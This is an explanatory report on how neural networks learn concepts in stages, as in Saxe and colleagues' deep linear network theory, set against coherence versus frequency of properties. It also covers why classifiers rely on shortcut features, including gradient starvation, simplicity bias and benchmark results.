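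Commentaries on the theory in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* raised broader objections. Marcus and Keil (2008), in *Concepts, correlations, and some challenges for connectionist cognition*, argued that few of the simulations do what Rogers and McClelland promise, and that the models are underconstrained and incomplete. Borsboom and Visser (2008), in *Semantic cognition or data mining?*, argued that the networks only categorise items statistically, which doesn't require a grasp of meaning. On their view, a change in how a network groups items wouldn't amount to a change in concepts.

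Majid and Huettig (2008), in *A crosslinguistic perspective on semantic cognition*, accepted that coherent covariation seems to explain a range of findings, but found it less clear how it would account for differences in how languages name the same things. Rumelhart's network offers part of an answer. It treats a name as one more property to predict, so a language that groups plants and animals differently would change which properties covary. This could fit the difference between English-speaking and Indonesian-speaking children, but testing it would require training networks on both naming systems.

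Rogers and McClelland (2008), in *A simple model from a powerful framework that spans levels of analysis*, replied that whether a simplification is useful or a serious flaw depends partly on what the model is for. They think models have purposes beyond fitting data and making predictions. The arbitrary colours do no harm if the model was meant to show that gradual learning can regroup concepts without any change in the training, because one working example is enough. But if it was meant to explain why children's concepts change when they do, the frequencies and the covariation need to come from what children see and hear.

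Rogers and McClelland had already conceded in their book that the simulations don't capture the full richness of human concepts. They suspected that the cause was the limited information they gave the network rather than the way it learns. Testing this on Carey's example would require a training set that includes non-living things, shows visible parts as often as colour, and includes hearts, breathing and death only occasionally.

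## How much coherence makes up for rarity?

In the simplest network for which this question has an exact answer, k properties that always occur together are initially learned √k times as fast as one property that appears equally often. Nine coherent properties can therefore make up for appearing only a third as often as a surface feature. If they appear only a quarter as often, the network learns the surface feature first, but the coherent properties still end up influencing its representation more.

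The theory behind this comes from *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018). To find out why networks like Rumelhart's learn in stages, the researchers simplified the network until they could work out by hand how it learns.

### A network without nonlinear units

Saxe and colleagues removed the nonlinear function from every unit, so that each unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs, and they call the result a deep linear network. The input x identifies an item. The first set of weights, W¹, turns x into the hidden pattern h = W¹x, and the second set, W², turns h into the predicted properties ŷ = W²h = W²W¹x.

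The hidden layer doesn't expand what the network can compute, because the product of two weight matrices is itself a matrix. A shallow network with one set of weights from input to output can make the same predictions, but it learns differently.

If the learning rate is small, the network sees many examples before its weights change much, and only averages over the training data matter. The weights then follow two equations:

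τ dW¹/dt = W²ᵀ (Σʸˣ − W²W¹Σˣ)

τ dW²/dt = (Σʸˣ − W²W¹Σˣ) W¹ᵀ

Σʸˣ measures how strongly each property is associated with each item in the training data, and Σˣ measures how similar the items' inputs are. The constant τ sets the unit of time and is larger when the learning rate is lower. The expression in brackets is the difference between the associations in the data and those the network has learned so far.

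Each equation multiplies this gap by the other set of weights, so as one set grows, the other can grow faster. The same feedback separated the plants from the animals in the eight-item network. The shallow network has only one set of weights, so it lacks this feedback.

### Splitting the data into modes

Saxe and colleagues solved the equations by splitting Σʸˣ into modes, using a standard method called singular value decomposition:

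Σʸˣ = s₁u¹v¹ᵀ + s₂u²v²ᵀ + …

In each mode, v gives every item a position on some distinction, such as animal versus plant, and u gives every property a weight on the same distinction. The singular value s is the strength of the link. One of their training sets has the following pattern, where 1 means the item has the property.

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
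| Can move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Can fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Can swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This table has four modes. In the strongest, all four items have the same position, and its singular value is √7, or about 2.6. The next mode separates the animals from the plants, with a singular value of √3, or about 1.7. Of the last two, one separates the canary from the salmon and the other separates the oak from the rose, each with a singular value of 1. The animal–plant mode is stronger than these two because more properties vary along it.

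If the weights start out small and Σˣ treats all items as equally distinct, each mode grows independently. The network's own version of a mode has the same u and v as the data, but a strength a that starts at a small value a₀ and rises towards s:

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Growth is slow at first because a is small, and slow at the end because s − a is small. In between it is fast, so the curve is S-shaped:

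a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1) e^(−2st/τ))

A mode that starts at a small strength ε comes within ε of its limit in a time of about (τ/s) ln(s/ε). The logarithm changes slowly, so a mode with twice the singular value takes a little over half as long. The hidden pattern develops in the same order, because an item's position along each mode is √a times its value in v. The animals and plants move apart when the animal–plant mode grows, and the canary and salmon move apart later.

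In the shallow network, the corresponding equation is τ db/dt = s − b. Every mode approaches its limit at the same rate, reaching about 63% of it after a time τ, whether its singular value is 1.7 or 1. The stages therefore appear only if the data has a hierarchy of singular values and the network has a hidden layer.

The modes also explain why a network trained on accurate data can make a wrong prediction for a while. In the table, only the canary can fly. For the salmon, the shared mode contributes +¼ to "can fly", the animal–plant mode +¼, and the canary–salmon mode −½. These add up to the correct value, 0, but a network that has learned only the first two modes predicts ½. Saxe and colleagues plot this rise and fall, and prove that it can't happen in the shallow network, where every prediction moves steadily towards its correct value.

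Their solution holds for a network that has learned almost nothing when training begins. The initial weights must be small and roughly equal in strength across the two layers, and the learning rate must be well below 1/(s₁P), where P is the number of training examples. Learning can look quite different in a network that has already learned a good deal.

### What makes a category coherent

Psychologists have long held that some categories, like dogs, are more coherent than others, like red things that can't swim. But their definitions of coherence tended to be circular, because deciding which items belong in a category requires knowing which features matter, and vice versa. Saxe and colleagues propose measuring a category's coherence by the singular value of its mode, which depends on all the items and properties in the training set at once.

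They work out a simple case in which the category is buried in noise. A world has N_o objects and N_f features. In a category of K_o objects, each of K_f features is present with probability p, while elsewhere features are present with a lower probability q. Coherence is then

C = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f)

If C is 1 or less, the network doesn't learn the category at all. Above 1, it recovers the category more accurately as C rises.

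For example, suppose the features occur in 40% of the category's members and 10% of other things, which makes the first factor 1. In a world of 1,000 objects and 1,600 features, a category of 40 objects and 40 features has a C of about 1.26. Saxe and colleagues say that the network can easily learn this category, but its C is only slightly above the threshold. A category of 30 objects and 40 features would fall just below it.

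The formula multiplies the number of objects by the number of features, so more of one can make up for less of the other. A category of ten objects that share 160 features is as coherent as one of 40 objects that share 40. A property that is rare because few things have it, like a pouch, can still belong to a strong mode if enough other properties occur with it.

This also explains why the network has no built-in preference for broad categories. Saxe and colleagues generated data by letting features mutate along a family tree, and in that data broader distinctions had larger singular values. But they also constructed similarity patterns in which the middle or lowest level of a hierarchy had the largest singular values, because the categories at that level were especially unlike one another.

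### Trading frequency against coherence

The theory above assumes that every property is shown on every occasion. The extension below, which is new to this report and not from Saxe and colleagues' paper, accounts for how often each property is shown.

Suppose that training gives feedback on a property only on a fraction f of occasions, and that the network receives no error for it on the others. Averaged over many occasions, the error on that property is f times as large, so its mode follows

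τ da/dt = 2fa(s − a)

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1) e^(−2fst/τ))

The fraction f appears only in the rate, so rarity slows the mode down but its final strength is still s. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) gives a precedent in networks whose pathways are switched on for some examples and off for others. The probability that a pathway is on multiplies both correlation matrices, which has the same effect as f.

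This example uses eight of Rogers and McClelland's items. The canary, sunfish, daisy and sunflower are yellow, and the robin, salmon, rose and maple are red. Each colour has two animals and two plants, so colour gives no information about whether an item is an animal or a plant. The network learns one surface property, "is yellow", and nine coherent properties that each separate the animals from the plants, such as "can move". A property is +1 for items that have it and −1 for those that don't.

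One such property is a row of eight numbers whose squares add up to 8, so the colour mode has a singular value of √8, about 2.83. The nine coherent properties form a single mode with a singular value of √72, about 8.49. Each item has its own input unit, and the correlations are sums over the items, so Σˣ is the identity matrix. Colour appears every time in training, each coherent property appears a quarter of the time, and both modes start at 0.01.

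The table shows how the two modes grow and how a new fact would spread before and after the network regroups its items, a question raised by the reorganisation simulation. Saxe and colleagues show that when a network learns that one item has a new property, its prediction of that property for another item is the overlap between the two items' hidden patterns, divided by the squared length of the first item's pattern. The last two columns apply this formula to the fact that a canary can queem.

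| Time | Colour mode | Coherent mode | "Can queem" for the daisy | "Can queem" for the robin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5τ | 0.16 | 0.08 | +0.32 | −0.32 |
| 1.0τ | 1.43 | 0.64 | +0.38 | −0.38 |
| 1.5τ | 2.67 | 3.45 | −0.13 | +0.13 |
| 2.0τ | 2.82 | 7.22 | −0.44 | +0.44 |
| 3.0τ | 2.83 | 8.46 | −0.50 | +0.50 |

The colour mode reaches half its final strength at about 1.0τ and the coherent mode at about 1.6τ. The coherent mode overtakes the colour mode at about 1.4τ and ends up three times as strong. Before 1.4τ, the network extends the new fact from the canary to the daisy, which is also yellow, and afterwards to the robin, which is also an animal.

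The dominant grouping changes because a new mode outgrows the old one, not because the network unlearns anything. Its prediction that canaries are yellow keeps improving, and the canary and the robin never move closer together. Between 1.0τ and 3.0τ, the squared distance between their hidden patterns grows from 0.71 to 1.41. But the squared distance between the canary and the daisy grows from 0.32 to 4.23, so the robin becomes the canary's nearer neighbour.

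A general rule follows from the growth rates. While a mode is small, it grows exponentially at the rate 2fs/τ. With N items, a single surface property has a singular value of √N, and a set of k coherent properties has one of √(kN). If training shows the surface property with frequency f₁ and the coherent ones with frequency f₂, the surface mode grows faster as long as

f₁√N > f₂√(kN), or √k < f₁/f₂

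The number of items cancels out. In the example, √k is 3 and the ratio of the frequencies is 4, so the network learns colour first. With 16 coherent properties, the two modes would start out at the same rate, and the coherent one would be ahead throughout because its limit is higher. At the six-to-one ratio in Rogers and McClelland's simulation, the rule would require 36 coherent properties. At a hundred to one, it would require 10,000, although any two coherent properties would eventually form a stronger mode than the colour.

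The time a mode takes to reach half its strength also depends on how much it has to grow. When this is taken into account, the example would need 27 coherent properties, rather than 16, for them to be learned before colour. The extra properties are needed because of the logarithm in the learning time, and fewer are needed if the initial weights are smaller. With an initial strength of one in a million, 20 properties would be enough.

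Without its eight partners, a property shown a quarter of the time would take about 4.0τ to reach half strength, compared with 1.6τ for the coherent set. A shallow network would take four times as long to learn each rare property as to learn the colour, however many other properties occurred with it.

The rule also fits the order in which Rogers and McClelland's network learned properties that came in sets of six, in pairs and alone. For these three groups, the rule predicts initial growth rates in a ratio of roughly 2.4 to 1.4 to 1.

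The nine properties can appear at different times. When the learning rate is small, only averages matter, so a child could hear about movement one day and skin the next, and the two facts would still strengthen the same mode. But the calculation assumes that the nine properties covary perfectly across the items. Exceptions would lower the singular value, and colours that partly follow the animal–plant division would mix the two modes.

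### When an unseen property counts as absent

The result depends heavily on the target the network is given for a property that isn't shown. Many training sets record 1 for a property that is present and 0 for everything else, including properties that nobody mentioned. In the example, this would mean giving the coherent properties a target of 0 the three-quarters of the time that they aren't shown.

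The average target then shrinks to a fraction f of its former size, but the network's own predictions count in full every time. The mode follows

τ da/dt = 2a(fs − a)

and its limit is fs. For the coherent set this is 2.12, which is less than the 2.83 of the colour mode, so the network never regroups. The rule √k < f₁/f₂ now determines which mode ends up stronger, as well as which one grows faster at first. More training can't help, because the network has already learned the averages it was given.

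Treating unrecorded features as absent can also push a category below the coherence threshold. In the world of 1,000 objects, suppose that each object has a single record, which omits three-quarters of the object's features at random, and that the omitted features are counted as absent. The category's features then appear in 10% of its members and 2.5% of other things. Saxe and colleagues' formula now gives a C of about 0.29, down from 1.26, so the network fails to learn a category that it could have learned from complete records.

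Rumelhart's network can avoid this problem because its relation units indicate what kind of property a question is about. A question about a robin's colour gives "has wings" a target of 0, but the network can learn to leave wings off for questions about appearance and switch them on for questions about parts. Changing which of an item's properties are active in each context requires nonlinear units, because a linear network would simply add the effect of the relation to the effect of the item.

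### Networks that respond to context

In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to a task of this kind. The input gave an object and one of three contexts. Some of the object's properties were correct in every context and others in only one, so the network had to leave those off in the other two. The hidden units were ReLUs (rectified linear units), which output the sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise.

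A ReLU behaves like a linear unit that a switch turns on or off. So Jarvis and colleagues looked for a network of linear pathways, with switches fixed in advance, that would learn exactly as the ReLU network did. The network they found had four pathways. One pathway was always on and learned what the contexts had in common. Each of the other three was on in two of the three contexts, and together they learned the rest. This network's error closely followed the ReLU network's throughout training, and the two networks developed almost identical similarities between items.

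Jarvis and colleagues found that a network with a separate pathway for each context learned more slowly than one whose pathways were shared between contexts. They proved that removing a property or an input feature from the data never raises the data's largest singular value, so a pathway that handles more of them at once learns its first mode at least as fast as one that handles fewer. With four and five contexts they again found sharing, with each context pathway active in all contexts but one. The advantage of learning covarying properties together therefore holds in this nonlinear network, and it affects which units work together.

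The same approach suggests that a network tends to learn whichever solution it can learn fastest, which isn't always the simplest. In another of their tasks, the network could separate two classes either with a flat boundary, using one input dimension, or with the "exclusive or" pattern in the other two. When the gap between the classes along the single dimension was small enough, the ReLU network learned the more complex solution, although a flat boundary would still have worked.

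The method is only informative if a few pathways are enough, since a network with hundreds would be as hard to understand as the original. Someone also has to discover which switches to use. When Jarvis and colleagues added a second hidden layer, the timing varied across 100 training runs because the weights didn't always line up with the modes of the data at the same point. The networks still used a shared pathway and context pathways, but they didn't learn the exact optimal features on every run.

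Frequency affects nonlinear networks in a way that resembles the extension above. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) describes a network that learned many small tasks, each requiring it to judge whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Each task was rarer than the last, following a power law. The network mastered the tasks abruptly, one after another, and a simpler solvable model calibrated on the first jump predicted the later ones. The tasks were separate skills, however, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether coherence could have compensated for rarity.

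### How far the stages extend

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) gives a more general theory. A saddle is a point where the error is flat but not at a minimum, like the top of a mountain pass. Learning almost stops near a saddle, so the error stays on a plateau until the weights move away. Zhang and colleagues show that the best solution available to a small network reappears as a flat point, usually a saddle, in any larger network of the same design. A large network can therefore move from one saddle to the next, behaving first as if it had one unit, then two, and so on.

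A unit is a hidden neuron in an ordinary network, a filter in a convolutional network, and an attention head in the attention layers used by language models. In a deep linear network, adding a unit means adding a mode, so the theory includes Saxe and colleagues' stages as a special case.

But Zhang and colleagues found that the stages can have two different causes. In linear networks, they come from differences between the singular values. When the strongest direction in the weights has grown to full size, the size of the next is still about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁), where ε is the size of the initial weights and s₁ and s₂ are the first and second singular values. If ε is 0.001 and s₂ is a third of s₁, the second direction has only reached about 0.01, so the stages are distinct. If s₂ is nine-tenths of s₁, it has reached about 0.5, and the two directions grow almost together.

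In simplified attention layers, the stages come mainly from chance differences between the heads' initial weights. The head that starts largest grows much faster than the rest. When Zhang and colleagues made all the singular values equal, the intermediate plateaus disappeared in linear networks but only became shorter in the attention layers. Adding heads also shortened the plateaus, while adding hidden units to a linear network had little effect. A plateau in an attention-based network is therefore not good evidence that what it learns next is less coherent in the data.

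The stages also don't always appear. A network with large random initial weights starts far from the paths that connect the saddles, so it generally learns smoothly. Networks with tanh units, whose output is an S-shaped function of their input, first grow along the strongest mode but probably don't reach the later saddles. Rogers and McClelland's units also have S-shaped outputs, so their network may not fit the theory precisely, even though its concepts separated in the order the linear theory predicts.

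Zhang and colleagues analyse learning only in networks with two layers of weights, and offer conjectures about deeper ones. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves a result for deep networks, but only for the escape from the first saddle. On the best escape route, one direction dominates the weights, and more so in later layers. In the sixteenth layer, for example, its singular value is at least twice as large as any other.

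*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) follows the whole sequence for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, and claims to be the first rigorous account of such learning with nonlinear units. The analysis requires inputs that are all at right angles to one another, which is true of Rumelhart's separate item units but not of photographs of cats and dogs.

For larger networks, the evidence is mostly observational. In the doctoral thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tracked the singular values of the weights in networks for image, speech and language tasks, and found that the strongest directions settled earlier than the others. This fits the theory, but the singular values of a network's weights are not the same as those of its training data. Nobody has a table of items and properties for everything a language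 model reads, so it is hard to check whether the directions that settled first were the most coherent. The order can also depend on the training method. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), an idealised version of the Muon optimiser learns all modes at the same speed.

*Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks change during training, reviews evidence that they learn simple statistics before complex ones, such as the average of each class before the correlations within it. It suggests that networks might actually be biased towards patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that simple patterns may just be more common in nature or in the data people collect. The linear theory can't settle this for natural data, because a mode can be strong either because it is frequent or because it is coherent. Distinguishing the two requires training sets in which frequency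 and coherence vary separately, like the two groupings of eight items.

Even then, the calculation leaves out differences in how easily surface and coherent properties can be extracted from the input. It sets Σˣ to the identity, which treats every item as equally distinct at the input, so no feature is easier to extract than another. This suits Rumelhart's network, which has a separate input unit for each item. In a photograph, however, a colour can be easier to extract than other features, and neither f nor s describes that advantage.

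## Why do classifiers settle for surface features?

A classifier learns both the core feature and the shortcut from the error on a single label. Once the shortcut gives the right answer for most training examples, little error is left to drive further learning. Rumelhart's network had a separate error for every property, so it could keep learning about an item's wings after it had learned the item's colour.

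In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of one problem, shortcut learning. They also noted related problems in comparative psychology, education and linguistics. The best-known animal case is Hans, a horse that in 1904 seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping its hoof but was responding to its trainer's unconscious signals.

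### One label and many features

In the reorganisation simulation, the errors on wings and feathers could still group the birds together after the error on colour had faded. A classifier that takes colour, wings and feathers as input and outputs only "bird" or "not a bird" has just one error, on the label. If colour happens to predict the label in training, learning about colour reduces that error, and there are no separate errors on wings and feathers to drive further learning.

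The linear theory leads to the same conclusion. With a single label, the matrix Σʸˣ has only one row and therefore only one mode. The √k advantage came from the network having to predict k properties together, so it disappears when there is only one label to predict.

Covariation among input features can still matter, but it may favour the wrong features. If k input units carry the same signal, they act like a single unit with a signal √k times as large. Hermann and colleagues count this repetition as a form of amplification, which makes a feature more available. It amplifies a bird's outline, but also the background, which often covers more of the picture.

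This explanation is inferred by combining the connectionist work with the work on shortcuts. If it is right, a network should rely less on shortcuts when it is trained on other targets in addition to the label. Some experiments discussed below are relevant to that prediction, but none tests it in isolation. The other half of the explanation, the fading error, has more direct evidence.

### Gradient starvation

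Most classifiers learn by minimising a measure of error called cross-entropy. When there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, the error on an example x is

log(1 + e^(−m)), where m = y·f(x)

Here f(x) is the network's output and m is the margin, which is positive when the answer is right and grows as the network becomes more confident in that answer. The gradient weights each example by 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 when the margin is 0 but only about 0.007 when the margin is 5.

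In the earlier example of 1,000 cat photographs, ten of which show hairless cats, every margin is close to 0 before training, so the photographs push the network towards using shape with a total weight of 500. If the network then learns to rely on fur, it might reach a margin of 5 on the furry cats and −5 on the hairless ones. The 990 furry cats would then have a total weight of about 6.6, and the ten hairless cats about 9.9. The push towards shape would be around 3% of its original strength, even though shape is the better predictor. The network can also classify the ten hairless cats correctly by memorising their photographs.

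*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) analysed a case in which one feature appeared in every example of a class and another appeared in only some. The network learned the rarer feature more slowly because the common one had already reduced the error. The paper introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this effect.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to features that differ in strength. They trained a network with 500 hidden ReLU units to separate two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, which left its boundary very close to some of the points. Training for longer didn't help,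 nor did several standard ways of preventing overfitting.

They also proved that, in very wide networks with two features whose learning is linked, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's response to the weaker one at the end of training. Starvation can therefore do more than delay the learning of a feature.

The proof doesn't explain why one feature is stronger. Hermann and colleagues point out that this measure of strength combines how well a feature predicts the label with how easily the network can extract it.

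### Simplicity bias and the head start

Gradient starvation favours the feature the network learns first, which is often the simplest. Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient training to learn simpler functions of the input before, and sometimes instead of, more complex ones. Hermann and Lampinen found that networks can rely on a feature linearly related to the label even when a nonlinearly related feature predicts the label better.

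In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) varied the complexity of a spurious feature and the strength of its correlation with the label. Networks learned the core feature more slowly when the spurious one was simpler or more strongly correlated with the label. But they didn't always learn the two features in separate phases, with the spurious feature first and the core feature later.

A simple formula shows how the number of examples and the strength of a feature combine. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, show that a very wide network starts by learning the spurious feature faster if

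β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and α is the share of examples in the majority group. The term 2α − 1 is the majority's share minus the minority's. If the shortcut agrees with the label on 95% of examples, this term is 0.9, so the shortcut needs to be only about 11% stronger than the core feature to get ahead. The condition describes the start of training and doesn't determine which feature the network relies on at the end.

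### Setting availability against predictivity

Hermann and colleagues tested whether a network would rely on a more available feature over a more predictive one by varying availability and predictivity separately in the artificial data described earlier. The core feature had a predictivity of 0.9. The shortcut had the same or lower predictivity but higher amplification. Within each class, the two features had a correlation of 0.6.

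They compared each network with linear discriminant analysis, a standard method that finds the best possible classifier for data of this kind. If the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85, these settings imply that the best classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times the shortcut's weight. This classifier is right 90.7% of the time, compared with 90% for the core feature alone, so the shortcut adds very little. Amplifying the shortcut doesn't change this, because a classifier can offset a 64-fold amplification by dividing the shortcut's weight by 64.

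The networks didn't fully make this correction. The standard network had eight layers of ReLU units and was trained on 3,200 examples. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, it relied more on whichever was more available. With enough amplification, it relied more on the shortcut even when the shortcut was less predictive. In one example, its shortcut bias was 0.53, on a scale where 0 matches the best classifier and 1 is the maximum.

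When the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and 64 times the core feature's amplification, deeper networks had a larger bias toward the shortcut than shallower networks on the same data. When the two features were equally predictive and only the activation function changed, networks with ReLU or tanh units had a larger bias than networks with linear units. Nesting the core feature inside a random network also increased the bias.

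Researchers tested the same effect in images by drawing a circle and a square in each picture and using the colour of each shape to carry one of the features. The circle's colour was the shortcut. As the circle grew from one to five times the area of the square, the image classifier ResNet-18 became more biased towards the circle's colour, although both colours predicted the label equally well. When the circle was four times as large, the network was biased towards its colour even if the square's colour was the better predictor. This could help explain why classifiers use backgrounds.

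Experiments with more natural images point the same way as those with artificial data. The Waterbirds dataset combines photographs of birds with separate photographs of land or water, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Making the bird larger, removing patches of the background or turning the background grey all made ResNet-18 more accurate on images where the background didn't match the bird.

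These networks minimised squared error, while Pezeshki and colleagues proved their result for cross-entropy. Starvation under cross-entropy therefore can't be the only reason networks prefer available features.

### Why linear and ReLU networks differ

Hermann and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel to explain the effect of nonlinear units. The kernel k(x, x′) measures how much a small training step on input x′ changes the network's output for input x. In an extremely wide network, the kernel hardly changes during training, so its initial form determines what the network learns.

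We can split a kernel into eigenfunctions, much as we split a table of items and properties into modes. Each eigenfunction is a pattern of outputs over all possible inputs, and its eigenvalue sets how quickly the network learns that pattern.

For a linear network and the researchers' two-feature data, the kernel has only one eigenfunction with a non-zero eigenvalue, a weighted sum of the two features. In their formula, making one feature more available in training multiplies all the network's predictions by the same number, so the network doesn't become more sensitive to one feature than to the other.

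The kernel of a ReLU network with one hidden layer has two such eigenfunctions, one of which is curved. Changing a feature's availability now changes the proportions in which the network combines them, so the pattern of its predictions changes too. Hermann and colleagues show that which feature has more influence depends on the sign of

α₁²μ₁² − α₂²μ₂²

where α is a feature's amplification and μ increases with its predictivity. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product αμ. For example, a core feature with a predictivity of 0.9 has a μ of about 1.28, and a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 has a μ of about 1.04. According to the formula, the shortcut has more influence once its amplification is about 1.24 times that of the core feature.

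The formula gives the direction of the bias but not its size. The difference in sensitivity first appears in the ninth derivative, so it could be very small for small changes in availability. The proof also replaces the ReLU kernel with a simpler approximation and assumes that the examples in each class lie close together.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, removed the assumption that examples lie close together, and found that linear networks can also favour shortcuts. They considered data that fall into clusters, with most examples in clusters that share the shortcut. If the centres of the clusters lie in perpendicular directions, the eigenvalue for the direction of cluster k is

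λ_k = V + π_k‖μ_k‖²

Here π_k is the share of the examples in the cluster, ‖μ_k‖ is the distance of its centre from the origin, and V is the average scatter within clusters. Larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns their directions faster. Once training has finished, the size of the weight on that direction is

π_k‖μ_k‖ / (V + π_k‖μ_k‖²)

Suppose one cluster contains 90% of the examples and another contains 10%, and both centres are at a distance of 1. If the scatter V is 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.91, so the smaller cluster has almost as much influence as the larger one. If V is 1, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09. Scatter alone can therefore remove most of a minority group's influence on the final classifier.

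This result is compatible with Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear networks lack the bias, because the two groups use different baselines. The weights in the formula above are those of the best linear rule for squared error. Hermann and colleagues subtract the best classifier's reliance on the shortcut from the network's, so a linear network can rely heavily on a majority feature and still have no shortcut bias by their measure.

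Lim and colleagues also examined penalising large outputs, a proposed remedy for gradient starvation meant to stop the margin from growing too far. They proved that when the penalty is very strong, a linear network trained with cross-entropy reaches the same boundary as one trained with squared error, so it can still rely mainly on the shortcut.

A fixed kernel means that the network's internal features hardly change, so these theories explain little about how representations form. A more recent theorem applies to a network that learns new features.

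### A theorem about a simple shortcut and a harder rule

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a task in which each input is a list of d numbers, all either +1 or −1. The label depends on the first two:

y = −x₁x₂

The label is +1 if x₁ and x₂ differ and −1 if they are the same, a pattern called "exclusive or" (XOR). The third number, x₃, is the shortcut. It equals the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples, the majority group, and has the opposite sign in the rest. The other numbers are random noise.

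The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and both sets of weights start small. It trains on fresh batches with cross-entropy loss. LaBonte and Muthukumar track how much of each hidden unit's incoming weights points towards x₃ and how much towards the XOR rule. Learning goes through three phases.

In the first, very short phase, each unit's weight from x₃ takes on the same sign as the unit's outgoing weight. In some units the two weights start with opposite signs, so x₃ pushes the output the wrong way through them. Once the signs match, every unit helps the network use x₃ to answer.

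In the next phase, the weights from x₃ grow exponentially, because a larger outgoing weight strengthens the gradient on the incoming one, and vice versa. The XOR part of the weights can also grow by a roughly constant factor at each step, but its initial push is only about 1/√d as large, or a hundredth if d is 10,000. By the end of this phase, the network gives x₃ as its answer for almost every input.

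The third phase takes up most of the training. Let m be the typical margin on the majority, so that the margin on the minority is about −m. If ψ = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), the weight from x₃ grows at a rate proportional to

(1 − λ)(1 − ψ) − λψ = 1 − λ − ψ

The first term is the majority's push towards x₃, and the second is the minority's push away from it. As the margin increases, ψ approaches 1 and the majority's push weakens, as in gradient starvation. The limit on the XOR part's growth contains a factor of e^(−m), so the shortcut also slows the growth of the feature that would correct its mistakes.

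By the theorem, with probability approaching 1 as d increases, the network's accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and 0 on the minority. It does worse than guessing on the minority because it follows x₃, which is always wrong there. Margalit Glasgow had earlier proved that this kind of network can learn XOR alone from only slightly more than d examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network is trained on at least about as many examples and still fails to learn the rule.

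The theorem requires the correlation to be nearly perfect. The minority's share of the data, λ, must be much smaller than 1/log d, where d is the input length, so it approaches zero as inputs get longer. Only the third phase needs this condition, which keeps the minority's influence on training from catching up with the majority's. The theorem also covers only a limited training run, so it doesn't rule out the network learning XOR later.

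If λ stays constant, the two pushes balance when ψ reaches 1 − λ. LaBonte and Muthukumar offer preliminary evidence that the network can then learn the rule, from simulations of a network with ten hidden units and inputs of 100 numbers. With a large enough minority, the weights from x₃ grew too far and then shrank, and several units learned XOR after about 500 steps. The units split into two groups, one for XOR and one for the shortcut, and the shortcut never completely disappeared. Qiu and colleagues had found a similar split in their experiments.

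A simplified calculation for one hidden unit gives the time when the XOR part overtakes the shortcut. If the XOR part starts at a size of 0.01, it takes nearly five times as long to overtake the shortcut when the minority is 1% as when it is 10%. The calculation leaves out interactions between units, so it's only a rough guide to how many counterexamples a real network needs.

### Shortcuts in recent classifiers

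Modern image and text classifiers still do much worse when a shortcut fails. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained networks from scratch on five standard benchmarks. Three of these, Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, group the test data by whether a feature such as the background agrees with the label, and report accuracy on the worst group. In CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, the shortcut is a person's gender, because very few men in the data are blond. Camelyon17 tests classifiers on slides of cells from a hospital not in the training data. FMoW tests them on satellite images taken later than the training images, and reports accuracy on the worst region.

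The table gives the accuracy percentages reported by Li and colleagues. The "ordinary test" resembles the training data, and the "hard test" is the worst group, the new hospital, or the worst region at a later time.

| Benchmark | Standard classifier, ordinary test | Standard classifier, hard test | Generative classifier, ordinary test | Generative classifier, hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 32.2 | 96.8 | 79.4 |
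| CelebA | 92.4 | 50.5 | 91.2 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2 | 78.3 | 98.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 27.5 | 62.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments (text) | 90.6 | 53.3 | 79.8 | 61.4 |

The standard classifier's 32.2% on Waterbirds is well below the 50% that guessing would give, so it must often have classified by the background instead of the bird. The other drops are harder to interpret, since a minority group or data from a new hospital can also be hard to classify for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

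Architecture affects how strongly a network responds to a shortcut, but newer designs aren't necessarily safer. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) added artificial shortcuts to training images and tested networks with and without them. Convolutional networks trained with a low learning rate were less likely to depend entirely on the shortcuts. When a shortcut was present, vision transformers made almost no use of the images' distinctive features, especially if they had no information about each patch's position.

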